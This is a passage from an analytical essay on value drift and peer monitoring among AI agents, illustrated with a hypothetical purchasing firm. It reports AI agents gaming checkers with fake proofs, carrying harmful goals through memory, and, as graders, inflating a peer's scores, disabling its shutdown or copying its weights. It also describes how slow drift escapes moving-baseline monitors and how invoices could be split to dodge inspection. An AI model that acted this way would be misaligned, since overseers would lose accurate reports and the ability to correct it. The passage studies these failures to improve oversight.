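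Hu and colleagues also derive a condition under which a small amount of cheating grows. Let x be the share of cheats among submissions that pass the tests, and let each agent read k of these submissions. Let θ be the probability that an agent cheats successfully after reading exactly one cheat, and u the probability that it passes honestly after reading none. When x is small, an agent reads a cheat with a probability of about kx, so it cheats successfully with a probability of about kθx. It still passes honestly with a probability of about u. The share of cheats in the next round is therefore about (kθ/u)x, and cheating grows if R = kθ/u is greater than 1.

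Suppose each agent reads five submissions and copies a lone cheat 10% of the time. If agents pass honestly on 80% of attempts, R is 0.625, and a 2% share of cheats shrinks to about 1.3% in the next round. If they pass honestly on only 30%, R is about 1.7 and the share grows to about 3.3%, because fewer honest successes dilute the cheats. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, cheating persisted mainly on hard tasks. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, it increased after the original source had left, and the comments justifying the cheat became more frequent and more persuasive.

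The formula assumes that no agent cheats without seeing a cheat first, but some agents did so in the first rounds of Vaid's team experiment. It may still help explain why Vaid's rates are so high. A faulty test stops honest code from passing, so u is close to zero and almost all the accepted code comes from cheating. The purchasing agents face less risk if the firm's payment check is usually right. Their greatest risk comes from invoices that an honest agent cannot clear, such as those that arrive while the warehouse scanner is broken.

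In Hu and colleagues' experiments, separate reviewing models blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the original tests. A firm that wants an independent check on an invoice should therefore not tell the reviewer that the payment system has already approved it.

### Ideas in messages and goals in memory

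In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) reach a calmer conclusion about a related risk, which they call "real but currently limited". A "mind virus" is their term for an idea or goal that leads an agent that adopts it to pass it on to others. They tested such ideas in a team of six coding agents, and in long chains of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Some ideas spread in both settings.

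Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely in the chains, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a model's general ability did not reliably predict its susceptibility. Agents with a task often got distracted and forgot to pass the idea on. The content also changed as agents reworded it. In one chain, a demand for AI rights weakened into a general promise that agents would take one another seriously. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely, and some of the warned agents persuaded others to delete the idea from their files. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread ideas this way but no evidence of great success.

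This can be reconciled with Vaid's results. A mind virus spreads only if agents are persuaded to adopt an idea and keep repeating it, often at the expense of their own tasks. A cheat in a shared record helps an agent finish its task, so nobody has to argue for it. Vaid's agents were explicitly instructed not to use the cheat, but most still copied it once the record showed it as accepted. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim, because contact can spread a violation as readily as a good practice, especially when the violation works and honest effort does not.

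An incident outside the laboratory offers some evidence that rule-breaking spreads between agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports that when a group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, at least one agent cited its peers' conduct as a reason to continue. The evidence is hard to interpret because, as Anderson cautions, the agents may already have been inclined to misbehave.

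An agent can pass a goal to another through memory, even if the two never run at the same time. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested this in 20 scenarios with 11 models. In the first session, an agent's instructions gave it a harmful or unwanted goal, but it lacked the tools or opportunity to act on it. In the second, an agent with ordinary instructions received an unrelated task, the first agent's memory and the means to carry out the goal. In one scenario, the first agent wrongly regarded a folder of documentation as a security threat but could not delete it, so it left a note. The second agent, whose task was only to save some changes to a project, read the note and deleted the team's only copy of the documentation.

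When the first agent's instructions explicitly stated the harmful goal, the second agent acted on it in 58% of runs. Those instructions sometimes suggested carrying the goal into later sessions, so this figure is a poor guide to how often the problem would arise by itself. The 18% rate in runs where the instructions described only what the agent valued, and never told it to pursue a harmful goal or leave notes, is more informative. But even in those runs, Das and colleagues had written the values to produce a misaligned agent. Their experiments therefore show that memory can carry existing misalignment forward, but don't show that misalignment commonly arises.

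Vaid's notes hardly passed the cheating habit to a fresh agent, whereas some of the goals in Das and colleagues' study survived 100 sessions of unrelated work. The difference may be due to what the first agent was trying to do. Vaid's agents were solving a programming problem and had no particular reason to recommend the cheat to a successor. Das and colleagues' agents had an unfinished goal that they could achieve only through a later agent.

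Across 156 pairs of scenario and model, an AI auditor that screened memory entries cut successful transfers from 71% of runs to 34%. Removing the memory tool still left transfers in 11% of runs, because agents wrote their goals into ordinary files instead. If the purchasing firm replaced an agent that had drifted, it would therefore also need to check everything the agent had written, including files not meant as memory.

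## Drift and how it is measured

The purchasing firm must detect that an agent has drifted before it can replace it, so Premise 3 requires a way to measure drift. Researchers can measure drift fairly well in a single model. With a fixed reference and enough questions, they can detect changes of a few percentage points. Measurement works much less well for whole populations.

### What counts as drift

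To measure drift, a lasting change in how an agent applies its values, the firm has to choose an agent, a reference to compare it with, a set of test cases, a distance between two answers, and a threshold above which the distance counts. Let d(q) be the distance between the agent's answer to test case q and the reference answer. Over n test cases, the average distance is

D = (1/n) Σ d(q).

The agent has drifted if D is above the threshold and stays above it when the firm repeats the test.

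Suppose the firm gives the packaging agent fifty difficult invoices on its first day, and a manager approves its decisions as the reference. Six months later the firm gives the agent the same invoices and scores each decision 0 if it is unchanged and 1 if it has changed. If nine have changed, D, the average score, is 0.18. This is above a threshold of 0.10, so the agent has drifted if next week's test gives a similar result.

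The same number could have other causes. Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again, so some of the nine may be chance. The agent may have learned that a certain carrier now signs its slips electronically, and so accept a slip it once refused while following the rule as closely as before. Or the firm may have changed the rule, so that the reference is out of date and the agent is right to depart from it. A change of task can also look like drift. An agent that moves from packaging to software licences will meet more invoices without delivery records, so its everyday payments will look different even if its answers to the fifty test invoices stay the same.

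Asking each question many times shows how much the answers vary by chance, and test cases that state all the relevant facts remove most of the effect of new work or new knowledge. To recognise a legitimate update, the firm also needs a dated log of who changed the rules. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents whose behaviour depends mainly on a text file called SOUL.md, which some of them have permission to edit. If a manager edits that file, the agent has received new instructions, but if the agent makes the same edit itself, it may have drifted.

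An agent can also fail to follow its current instructions by sticking to an old goal. In one experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told a simulated trading agent to maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions so that it had to minimise emissions for 10 more. They counted a model as having switched if its drift from the old goal averaged more than 0.8 over those last 10 steps.

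### Asking the same questions again

The most direct method is to give a model the same cases before and after a possible change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) determined how far to trust the result. The test included 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline access that its task did not require, each in six wordings. Every model answered all 180 versions twice, and a separate model labelled each answer as aligned or not. Drift was the percentage-point difference between the changed model's share of aligned answers and a reference model's share.

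Kaplan first compared each model with itself, so the true difference was zero, but the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The difference was statistically significant for two of 40 model versions, the number expected by chance. A firm that saw a 3-point fall in a single test would therefore have little reason to act on it.

The smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned step by step before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving this threshold takes four times as many questions. Improving the labelling model would help much less, because it contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability.

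Rare violations are harder to track. Kaplan calculates that telling a 0.4% rate from a 0.9% rate would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and replies to different wordings of one question don't count as independent. If a purchasing agent wrongly pays four invoices in a thousand and that rate doubles, fifty test cases will not reveal the change.

Kaplan then created drift on purpose by training models further on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The reference was the same model trained on correct answers only. These are the results for Qwen:

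| Harmful share of the training answers | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

At a 75% harmful share, the test found no detectable drift with reasoning on, but the same weights gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often with reasoning off. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. Kaplan found little sign that the model was forming a bad intention in its reasoning and then disguising it, since its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. But if the firm tests its agents with reasoning on and later switches it off to save money, it learns very little from the test about the agents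 it is actually running.

The choice of reference model matters just as much. With reasoning off, the Qwen model trained only on correct medical advice had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 points lower than the original model's, which is a large drift if the original is the reference. Kaplan used the correctly trained model as the reference to isolate the effect of harmful advice, so that model's drift is zero by definition. A firm that wants to know whether further training has made its agent less safe should compare it with the original model.

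Kaplan tested two small open models in short chats, whereas an agent at work builds up a long history. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) names accumulated context, pressure from comments in the code and conflict with the model's own values as likely causes of drift. A test on a fresh copy of the agent could miss all three. *ContextEcho* (2026) partly addresses this by interrupting the long coding sessions of 23 models with the same 25 questions and scoring each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant). The questions concern the model's sense of identity and its preferences, so the purchasing firm would need to replace them with cases about payments before using the test. Each interruption also includes an instruction to set the coding task aside for a moment, which may make the test easy to recognise.

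### The Agent Stability Index

A firm may prefer to monitor its agents' ordinary work instead of setting tests. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index (ASI), which combines twelve measures into one score between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect stability. The measures fall into four groups: consistency of responses (30% of the score), use of tools (25%), coordination between agents (25%) and behavioural boundaries (20%). The last group covers the length of outputs, new kinds of error and how often people intervene. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index is then calculated over windows of 50 interactions, and it signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

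All of the evidence for the index comes from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows. In the simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and the task success rate was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones. These figures are projections from assumptions about how agents behave, so they can't show how often real agents drift or how much damage drift does.

The weights also make the index a poor measure of values. Each of the three measures of response consistency contributes a tenth of the total. If the packaging agent's decisions became completely different from its earlier ones, the measure of similar outputs would fall from 1 to 0, but if its tools, message lengths and other habits stayed perfectly stable, its ASI would still be 0.90, well above the alarm level. Agreement between agents also raises the score, so seven agents that all came to accept courier's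 notices could look more stable than seven that were arguing about them. Kaplan saw a milder case of a total hiding change in a preliminary run, where the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not move although two had clearly shifted. A composite index may still help a firm notice that something about an agent has changed, as long as the firm also watches the parts separately.

### Following a whole population

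One way to measure drift among thousands of agents is to track the group as a whole. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) did this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had about 2.6 million registered agents. They used a language model to convert every post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers, and averaged the lists for each day. After an early burst of activity, the daily averages were almost identical from one day to the next, but individual posts remained very different from one another. Li and colleagues also found that agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked to.

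Agents can drift a good deal while their average stays stable. If half became stricter about a rule and half became laxer, the average might not move at all. The numbers also depend heavily on a post's subject, so a post in favour of paying without a delivery record may get similar numbers to a post against it.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and reports less stability. Agents matched their declared personas only weakly at the start, and the match weakened further as they interacted. After an agent received many upvotes from other agents, its posts also moved away from its persona. The two studies disagree partly because they measure drift from different reference points, and an agent can move away from its declared persona without shifting the daily average. But they do seem to conflict on whether agents respond to feedback, and neither ran an experiment that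 could settle the question.

Changes in membership can also look like drift. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), the number of agents active on Moltbook peaked near 124,000 a week and then fell more than tenfold. In a group of 100 agents, for example, 80 might insist on delivery records and 20 might not. If 60 of the strict agents leave, the lax share rises from 20% to 50%, although no agent has changed its mind. Tracking each agent separately would solve this problem, but a change of model could still look like drift. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) covers 90,704 active agents in a public archive that does not record which model each one used, so an agent whose owner replaced its model would appear to have drifted suddenly. The purchasing firm can more easily distinguish these changes from drift because it knows which agents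 it runs, which models they use, and when it changed them.

### Reading a change from activations

Problems may show up late in what an agent writes, so some researchers examine the model's internal activations. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) record an agent's activations at the last token it writes and compare them with the average from runs known to be harmless. If h is the agent's list of activations, scaled to length 1, and μ is that average, the distance between them is 1 − h·μ. The system flags an agent when this distance exceeds a threshold.

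Xu and colleagues' detector scored an F1 of 0.94 when agents worked in fixed rounds and 0.93 when they worked at their own pace. F1 combines the share of real cases that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Methods that relied on the pattern of messages between agents scored 0.72 and 0.38. But Xu and colleagues were detecting attacks, in which an outsider corrupts an agent through its prompts, memory or messages, and an agent whose standards slip a little each week may never stand out as clearly.

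*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) describes another detector, which catches single lapses. In its experiments, one agent held a secret its operator had told it never to share, and a second agent asked for it over as many as 20 rounds. Raghav trained a probe to read the first agent's activations just before each reply. On new episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of the 38 replies that gave the secret away and flagged 5.5% of the replies in episodes where the agent never gave in.

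The probe gave very late warning of a leak. Raghav measured accuracy by the chance that the probe ranked a real case above a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the development episodes, the probe scored 0.96 for whether the next reply would leak the secret, 0.67 for a leak in this round or the next, and 0.53 for whether the agent would ever leak it. A slow change in values would presumably show up over a longer period, if at all. A simple classifier that counted words in the latest message did almost as well as the probe on new episodes (0.96 against 0.98), so a firm that cannot inspect its models' internals may not lose much accuracy.

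It is also hard to know what a probe has detected. When the agent disclosed the secret immediately after reading it, Raghav's probe almost always raised an alarm, even if the rules permitted the disclosure. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) explains that a probe learns any difference between the two groups in its training data. If the firm trained one on drifted packaging agents and sound laboratory agents, the probe might only learn to recognise packaging. Kaplan's internal readings had a similar weakness. Training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model's behaviour less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful advice. The firm therefore needs to compare such a reading with one from a model that has had harmless training of the same kind. It also needs to recalibrate the reading whenever it updates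 the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) warns that an old threshold may no longer give the intended rate of false alarms after an update.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when drift is rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, of which 20 have drifted. Its test catches 90% of the drifted agents and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 drifted agents and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of the 67 flags are right, or about 27%. In general, if a share p of the agents have drifted, and the test catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of correct flags is

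ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

These assumptions are not unusually pessimistic. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes a monitor that, with its two larger models, flagged at most 4.2% of harmless runs. Using a 4.2% false alarm rate in the example raises the share of correct flags only to about 30%. In Raghav's test episodes, 24% of the flagged replies were real leaks.

If the seven purchasing agents overruled every colleague that such a test flagged, most of the agents they overruled would be sound. If the errors in two tests were independent, retesting the flagged agents would leave about 16 drifted agents and 2 or 3 sound ones, so roughly 87% of the remaining flags would be right. But a sound agent that fails because one test case has confusing wording will probably fail again. Raghav tried stopping an agent only when the probe and a second detector, which read the same conversation, agreed.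 This gave no detectable gain. At a strict setting, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, and the probe alone caught 10. A second check should use different evidence, such as the warehouse's own records.

Frequent testing makes false flags more likely. A sound agent with a 5% chance of being falsely flagged each week has a 93% chance of being flagged at least once in a year, if the errors are independent. They often aren't, which lowers this figure but means that the same few agents get flagged repeatedly.

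### When every agent moves the same way

In common drift, many agents move in the same direction. Suppose each of the seven purchasing agents pays 2% of invoices on a courier's notice alone in January and 30% by June. An agent that compares itself with its colleagues in either month finds no difference, but a manager who compares June with January finds a rise of 28 percentage points.

Agent i's behaviour can be written as r + c + eᵢ, where r is the reference, c is the change that all the agents share, and eᵢ is the agent's own departure. Subtracting the group average gives eᵢ − ē, where ē is the average of the individual departures, so the shared change c cancels out. Subtracting the reference gives c + eᵢ, which keeps the shared change. Comparison with peers can also make sound agents look like the ones that have drifted, as when five agents have moved from 2% to 30% on some measure and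 two have stayed at 2%.

Agents can drift together in several ways. The provider of the model behind all seven might update it without changing its name, the agents might copy the same bad precedent from the supplier file, or they may inherit drift from another agent. In the 2025 *Technical Report*, every agent tested strayed from its assigned goal under pressure. Simulated traders with a weakly worded instruction to maximise profit scored 0.51 to 0.93, where a higher score means more drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* found that newer models mostly resisted the original test but often drifted when they took over the history of an agent that had already drifted. If the firm started seven new agents from one drifted agent's history, they could all begin with the same fault and find nothing unusual about one another.

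A fixed reference catches drift that agents share, but it also flags agents that have only learned something. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) demonstrated this in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* with five simulated agents and 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, and most agents could learn the new answers only by asking one another. Helm and colleagues summarised the whole group's answers in one number at each step. Their monitor raised an alarm when this number fell outside μ ± kσ, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over a reference period and k sets the monitor's sensitivity.

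With a fixed reference period, the monitor kept raising alarms as the agents learned. Using the previous 200 steps as the reference period instead removed most of these alarms. Helm and colleagues then planted an agent that gradually began to give a set phrase instead of proper answers. The monitor detected this agent if it reached its full rate of bad answers within 10 steps. If the agent took 800 steps, the monitor's limits shifted with the change, and the group stayed largely within them while the other agents became less accurate.

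The same thing could happen at the purchasing firm. Suppose the share of invoices that the agents pay on a courier's notice rises by half a point a week, and the monitor raises an alarm at a gap of six points. A monitor that compares each week with a fixed starting figure raises the alarm after 12 weeks. One that compares each week with the average of the previous ten never raises it, because the gap never exceeds 2.75 points. Xu and colleagues' detector may have the same weakness. In the version for agents working in rounds, each update keeps 70% of the old normal pattern and takes 30% from agents that the detector has just passed as normal. After ten updates, the original pattern makes up less than 3% of the normal pattern that the detector uses.

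Helm and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a change below a certain size can escape any monitor with a moving reference period if it happens slowly enough. The proof spreads a fixed number of bad answers over more and more reference periods, so the shift within each period approaches zero while the total stays the same. It assumes that normal readings are independent and follow one stable distribution, which they admit was not true even in their simulation. They also conjecture that no monitor can both accept all genuine learning and catch every slow attacker.

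This trade-off is more troubling for values than for facts. An agent that held to the labour standards of 1900 would score perfectly against a reference written in 1900. The purchasing agents in the case of the small supplier and the broken warehouse scanner might start referring such invoices to a manager immediately. If the reference answer is "hold the payment", every referral counts as a departure. Whatever distance or threshold is chosen, D measures only how far the agents have moved, not whether they were right to move.

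This is a good reason not to punish every departure automatically, but it doesn't justify letting the reference move by itself. The firm can ask a manager to review the changed decisions and, if they are better, approve a new version of the reference. The firm should also keep the original, since a long series of small approved changes would otherwise amount to a moving reference. The agents should not be able to approve the new version themselves. In Kurishita's scheme the Federation maintains its own Ethical Baseline, so a group that had drifted together could vote to rewrite the standard, and the next test would find no drift.

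## Agents as monitors of their peers

A measure of drift is useful only if somebody acts on it. Premise 3 gives that job to the other agents, and it takes four steps. An agent has to notice what a colleague did, judge that it broke a rule, and report it. Then someone has to sanction the colleague by imposing a penalty or restriction, such as blocking its access to the payment system.

The purchasing agents could fail at any of these four steps. The fuel agent may never open the entry where the packaging agent recorded goods that had not arrived. It may read the entry but mistake it for normal practice. It may recognise the breach and keep quiet, or send a clear report to a mailbox that nobody reads. If each step succeeded 80% of the time once the previous one had, the group would stop only about 41% of breaches.

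### The DeepMind research swarm

All four steps appear in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published in September 2026. They ran 100 agents, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, to see how a large group would collaborate. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, nobody had set out to test for cheating.

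The agents worked on 71 mathematical problems, from easy exercises to unproved conjectures. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, message one another and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic checker accepted a proof, the software added it to the library and closed the problem to everyone else. Under the instructions, proofs had to be genuine, and any attempt to bypass the checker would earn no credit.

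In the first 57 minutes the agents honestly solved 37 problems. Then an agent named prover-theta found that it could leave a theorem's wording intact while changing what the symbols meant, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true. The checker looked at the wording and confirmed that the code ran, but did not fully check what the proof established. Other agents found the fake proofs in the library, worked out the method and passed it on in messages. About 27 minutes after the discovery, the checker had accepted proofs of all 34 remaining problems.

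Sixty-two agents never noticed the cheating. Of the 38 that did, 9 used the trick themselves (Paglieri and colleagues call them exploiters), 5 held back at first and then joined in (converts), and 24 refused and protested (whistleblowers). More agents failed at noticing than at any later step, although the evidence was in a library that all of them could read. Paglieri and colleagues, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026), attribute this to the speed of the cheating. The agents were also busy with their own proofs, and nobody had asked them to inspect anyone else's.

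One of the agents that converted to cheating had feared losing credit until it saw fake proofs pass, and then wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". It seems to have held back from cheating because it expected a penalty, so its earlier good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act as a monitor. Other converts had lost problems to cheating agents while working on them honestly. Each problem closed after the first accepted proof, so time spent on honest work put an agent further behind.

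The whistleblowers did a good deal with what they had. Prover-beta found the fakes after losing a difficult problem, warned three colleagues, filed bug reports and stopped work in protest. Prover-rho reproduced the flaw in its own workspace, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left. Others asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several proposed a sensible repair, in which the checker would compare the theorem that the code had actually proved with the original one. Even some of the converts reported the flaw they were using. (Leniency towards such agents is one way to break up collusion.)

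None of this saved any problems. The complaints went to a channel that nobody watched, and the researchers read them only after the run. Kumari (2026) notes in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the agents could not remove a fake proof, block its author, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. Controlled experiments suggest that a timely warning reduces copying, but a warning could not reopen a problem that the software had already closed.

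Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", as quoted by the technology site tbreak. They treat the library as a shared resource that fake proofs pollute, and draw on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities share resources such as fisheries and pastures without ruining them. Following Ostrom, they recommend that members help make the rules, have a way to settle disputes, and apply graduated sanctions, which start mild and become heavier for repeated or serious breaches. They expect patches to the checker to fall behind, because the exploiters are faster and more persistent.

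The comparison with a fishery is helpful but limited. Fishers who share a bay for decades have reputations to protect, whereas this swarm ran out of problems 85 minutes after it started. A better checker would also have stopped this trick without any sanctions, as the whistleblowers pointed out. Peer monitoring seems more useful where no exact check exists. A program can confirm that a proof matches its theorem, but not that a purchasing agent was right to treat a supplier's email as a delivery record.

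The times and percentages describe the first documented run. According to tbreak, the split into cheaters, converts and whistleblowers also appeared in independent runs. But every agent ran on the same model, so the 24 whistleblowers are not 24 separate pieces of evidence that AI agents in general will protest. One of them, prover-phi, guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems as a test of alignment, and an agent that suspects a test may protest more readily.

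Protest is also far from universal. Clark describes a case in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, asking for answers and sharing ways around their restrictions. Paglieri and colleagues contrast their own swarm with such cases, in which agents used hidden channels and showed little dissent. The swarm's open library let the cheating spread, but it also gave the whistleblowers their evidence, because agents such as prover-beta could read and audit the others' work.

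### Detecting a source that lies

Prover-rho could prove its case by running the code, but a purchasing agent usually has only other agents' reports of what happened and has to work out which to believe. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of this ability. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

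Anthropic compared the listener with two baselines. The lower one trusts everyone and averages all the reports. The upper one ignores the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. If a is the listener's accuracy, and n and u are those of the lower and upper baselines, the share of the possible improvement that the listener achieves is

(a − n) / (u − n).

For example, if trusting everyone gives 60% correct decisions and excluding the liar gives 90%, a listener that decides correctly 84% of the time has achieved 80% of the possible improvement.

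Newer Claude models did better than older ones, and the models ranked in the same order across four scenarios. In the routing task, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The best current models can therefore discount a lying source without prompting, at least when they also have three honest sources.

That condition may not hold among the purchasing agents. Suppose the packaging agent wrongly records a delivery and two colleagues copy its entry into their own notes. The laboratory agent, which has checked with the warehouse, contradicts three matching reports, and a listener that follows the upper baseline's rule would ignore the one honest source. The test also covers only facts and does not assess conduct. An agent that truthfully records that it paid on the basis of a courier's notice contradicts nobody, so a listener that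 looked only for inconsistencies would not flag it.

### Knowing something and not pressing it

An agent may hold the decisive evidence and still fail to convey it to the others. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which together pointed to the better one. A majority voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 runs with Mythos 5 agents, and in 17% to 36% of runs with the other models, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

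Anthropic compares this with human groups, whose members often keep quiet about what only they know or drop it once the others seem to agree. Making agents more sceptical would help them resist a lying scout, but they would also give less weight to a colleague who was the only one to have seen the missing delivery. The listener needs to know how reliable each source has been and whether it has something to gain, and agents that start every task afresh have no such history to consult.

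*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested how apparent agreement among other models affects a model's answers. According to AlphaSignal's summary, *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm's Wrong One*, the experiment covered 22,500 runs with three models. A model had to answer a question after reading that several named models had agreed on a wrong answer. In one setting, its accuracy fell from 100% to 23%, while a score for the validity of its internal reasoning averaged 0.68. The model apparently worked out the right answer to many questions but gave the wrong one.

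In another setting, the prompt named a single Claude auditor, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 10%. The model stopped engaging with the task rather than copying the wrong answer. If this happened in a working group, appointing a monitor could make the other agents less careful. The evidence for that is thin, however. As AlphaSignal points out, the experiment tested one model reading fixed text about supposed peers, which could not reply or change their positions.

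### A monitor with a limited budget

A firm that doesn't want to depend on volunteers can assign one agent to inspect the others, but it then has to decide how much that agent should inspect. *AgentSoV* (2026) explains that most safety checks on running agents either sit at fixed points or apply to every relevant step, and that checking every step becomes expensive when another language model has to judge each one. It also reports that no dedicated benchmark yet exists for deciding where to place monitors on a limited budget. In earlier work it cites, where and how a monitor collected its observations could matter more than the strength of its model.

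Some arithmetic shows what a small budget can achieve. Suppose the monitor inspects a random share b of all payments and recognises every improper one it sees. The chance that it catches at least one of k improper payments is

1 − (1 − b)ᵏ.

A firm that inspects a random 5% of payments has a 5% chance of catching a single improper payment, a 40% chance of catching at least one out of ten, and an 87% chance of catching at least one out of forty. Random inspection is therefore a reasonable defence against repeated improper payments but a poor one against a single large fraud. To catch large frauds, the firm could inspect all payments above a certain amount, but an agent that knew the amount could split an invoice to stay below it.

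The same calculation applies to the DeepMind swarm. A monitor that read one in twenty accepted proofs, chosen at random, would have had an 83% chance of opening at least one of the 34 fakes, and would more likely than not have found one by the fourteenth fake. If it could also freeze the library, it might have saved around half the problems. Reports from whistleblowers would have helped it choose what to read. That may be the best use for them, because a wrong report does little harm if it only directs an inspection.

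This all assumes that the monitor records what it finds. It may not record a bad result if it has worked with the agent it inspects and knows what that result will mean for that agent.

### Monitors that protect the agents they assess

Potter and colleagues (2026), a group led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, tested whether a model would do its job honestly if doing so would get another model shut down. All seven models they tested protected the other model at significant rates (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). They call this behaviour peer preservation. The term does not imply consciousness or real intent (Berkeley RDI, 2026, *Agentic AI Weekly*).

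The model under test worked for an invented AI company. In some scenarios it graded another agent's work, which the researchers had designed to fall below the shutdown threshold. In others it managed files on a server that also held the other agent's weights. Company documents or the model's own memory described how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The researchers did not instruct the model to protect anyone.

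Some models raised a peer's failing grade, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the peer's weights to another server. Some graded honestly only when they believed that people were watching. Two of the highest rates in the study came from Gemini 3 Flash, which disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro, which copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. All seven models also protected peers they had worked badly with, though much less than they protected trusted ones.

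Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. For a firm that relies on its monitor, an open refusal is much less dangerous than an inflated grade, because the manager knows that the assessment is missing.

An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, repeated the scenarios with five of the models and found that protection again increased with the trust score in most of them. The rates matched less well, falling within 10 percentage points of the published figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but differing by more than 20 for Gemini 3 Flash. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged set-up, they also got different results, perhaps because Google had altered the model. A figure such as 99.7% is therefore a poor guide to what the same product will do a few months later.

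The cause is uncertain. Kahn reports an earlier Google DeepMind finding that models schemed to prevent their own shutdown mainly when the prompt stressed how important their goal was. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her group suggested several explanations, including role-play, habits learned from human writing, a general aversion to harming other agents, and "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

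The replication is evidence against solidarity among AIs. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and found no significant difference across four models in how often the grader cheated. With about 50 runs per condition, it could have missed a modest difference, but the result fits a general reluctance to cause harm better than it fits loyalty to other AIs. This is reassuring about the models' motives, if they have any, but it doesn't make the grades more reliable.

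It is also unclear whether training removes the behaviour. In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, the combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct hardly changed over three stages of training. The model copied weights less often, but it became more likely to behave well only when observed. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash protected its peers more and GPT-5.2 protected them less. A firm therefore cannot assume that a newer monitor, or one that reasons more, will be more honest.

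The effects may be milder in ordinary work. The scenarios showed the model a trust score and the threat of shutdown directly, and few company files include ratings of how well two agents get on. Another language model also scored much of the conduct. But Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied weights when the researchers used the kind of software that companies use to run agents. The purchasing firm could reduce the temptation by removing the agents' names from the invoices it sends to the monitor, and by not telling the monitor what will happen to an agent that does badly. Both precautions are standard with human examiners and take little effort.

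### Letting agents punish one another

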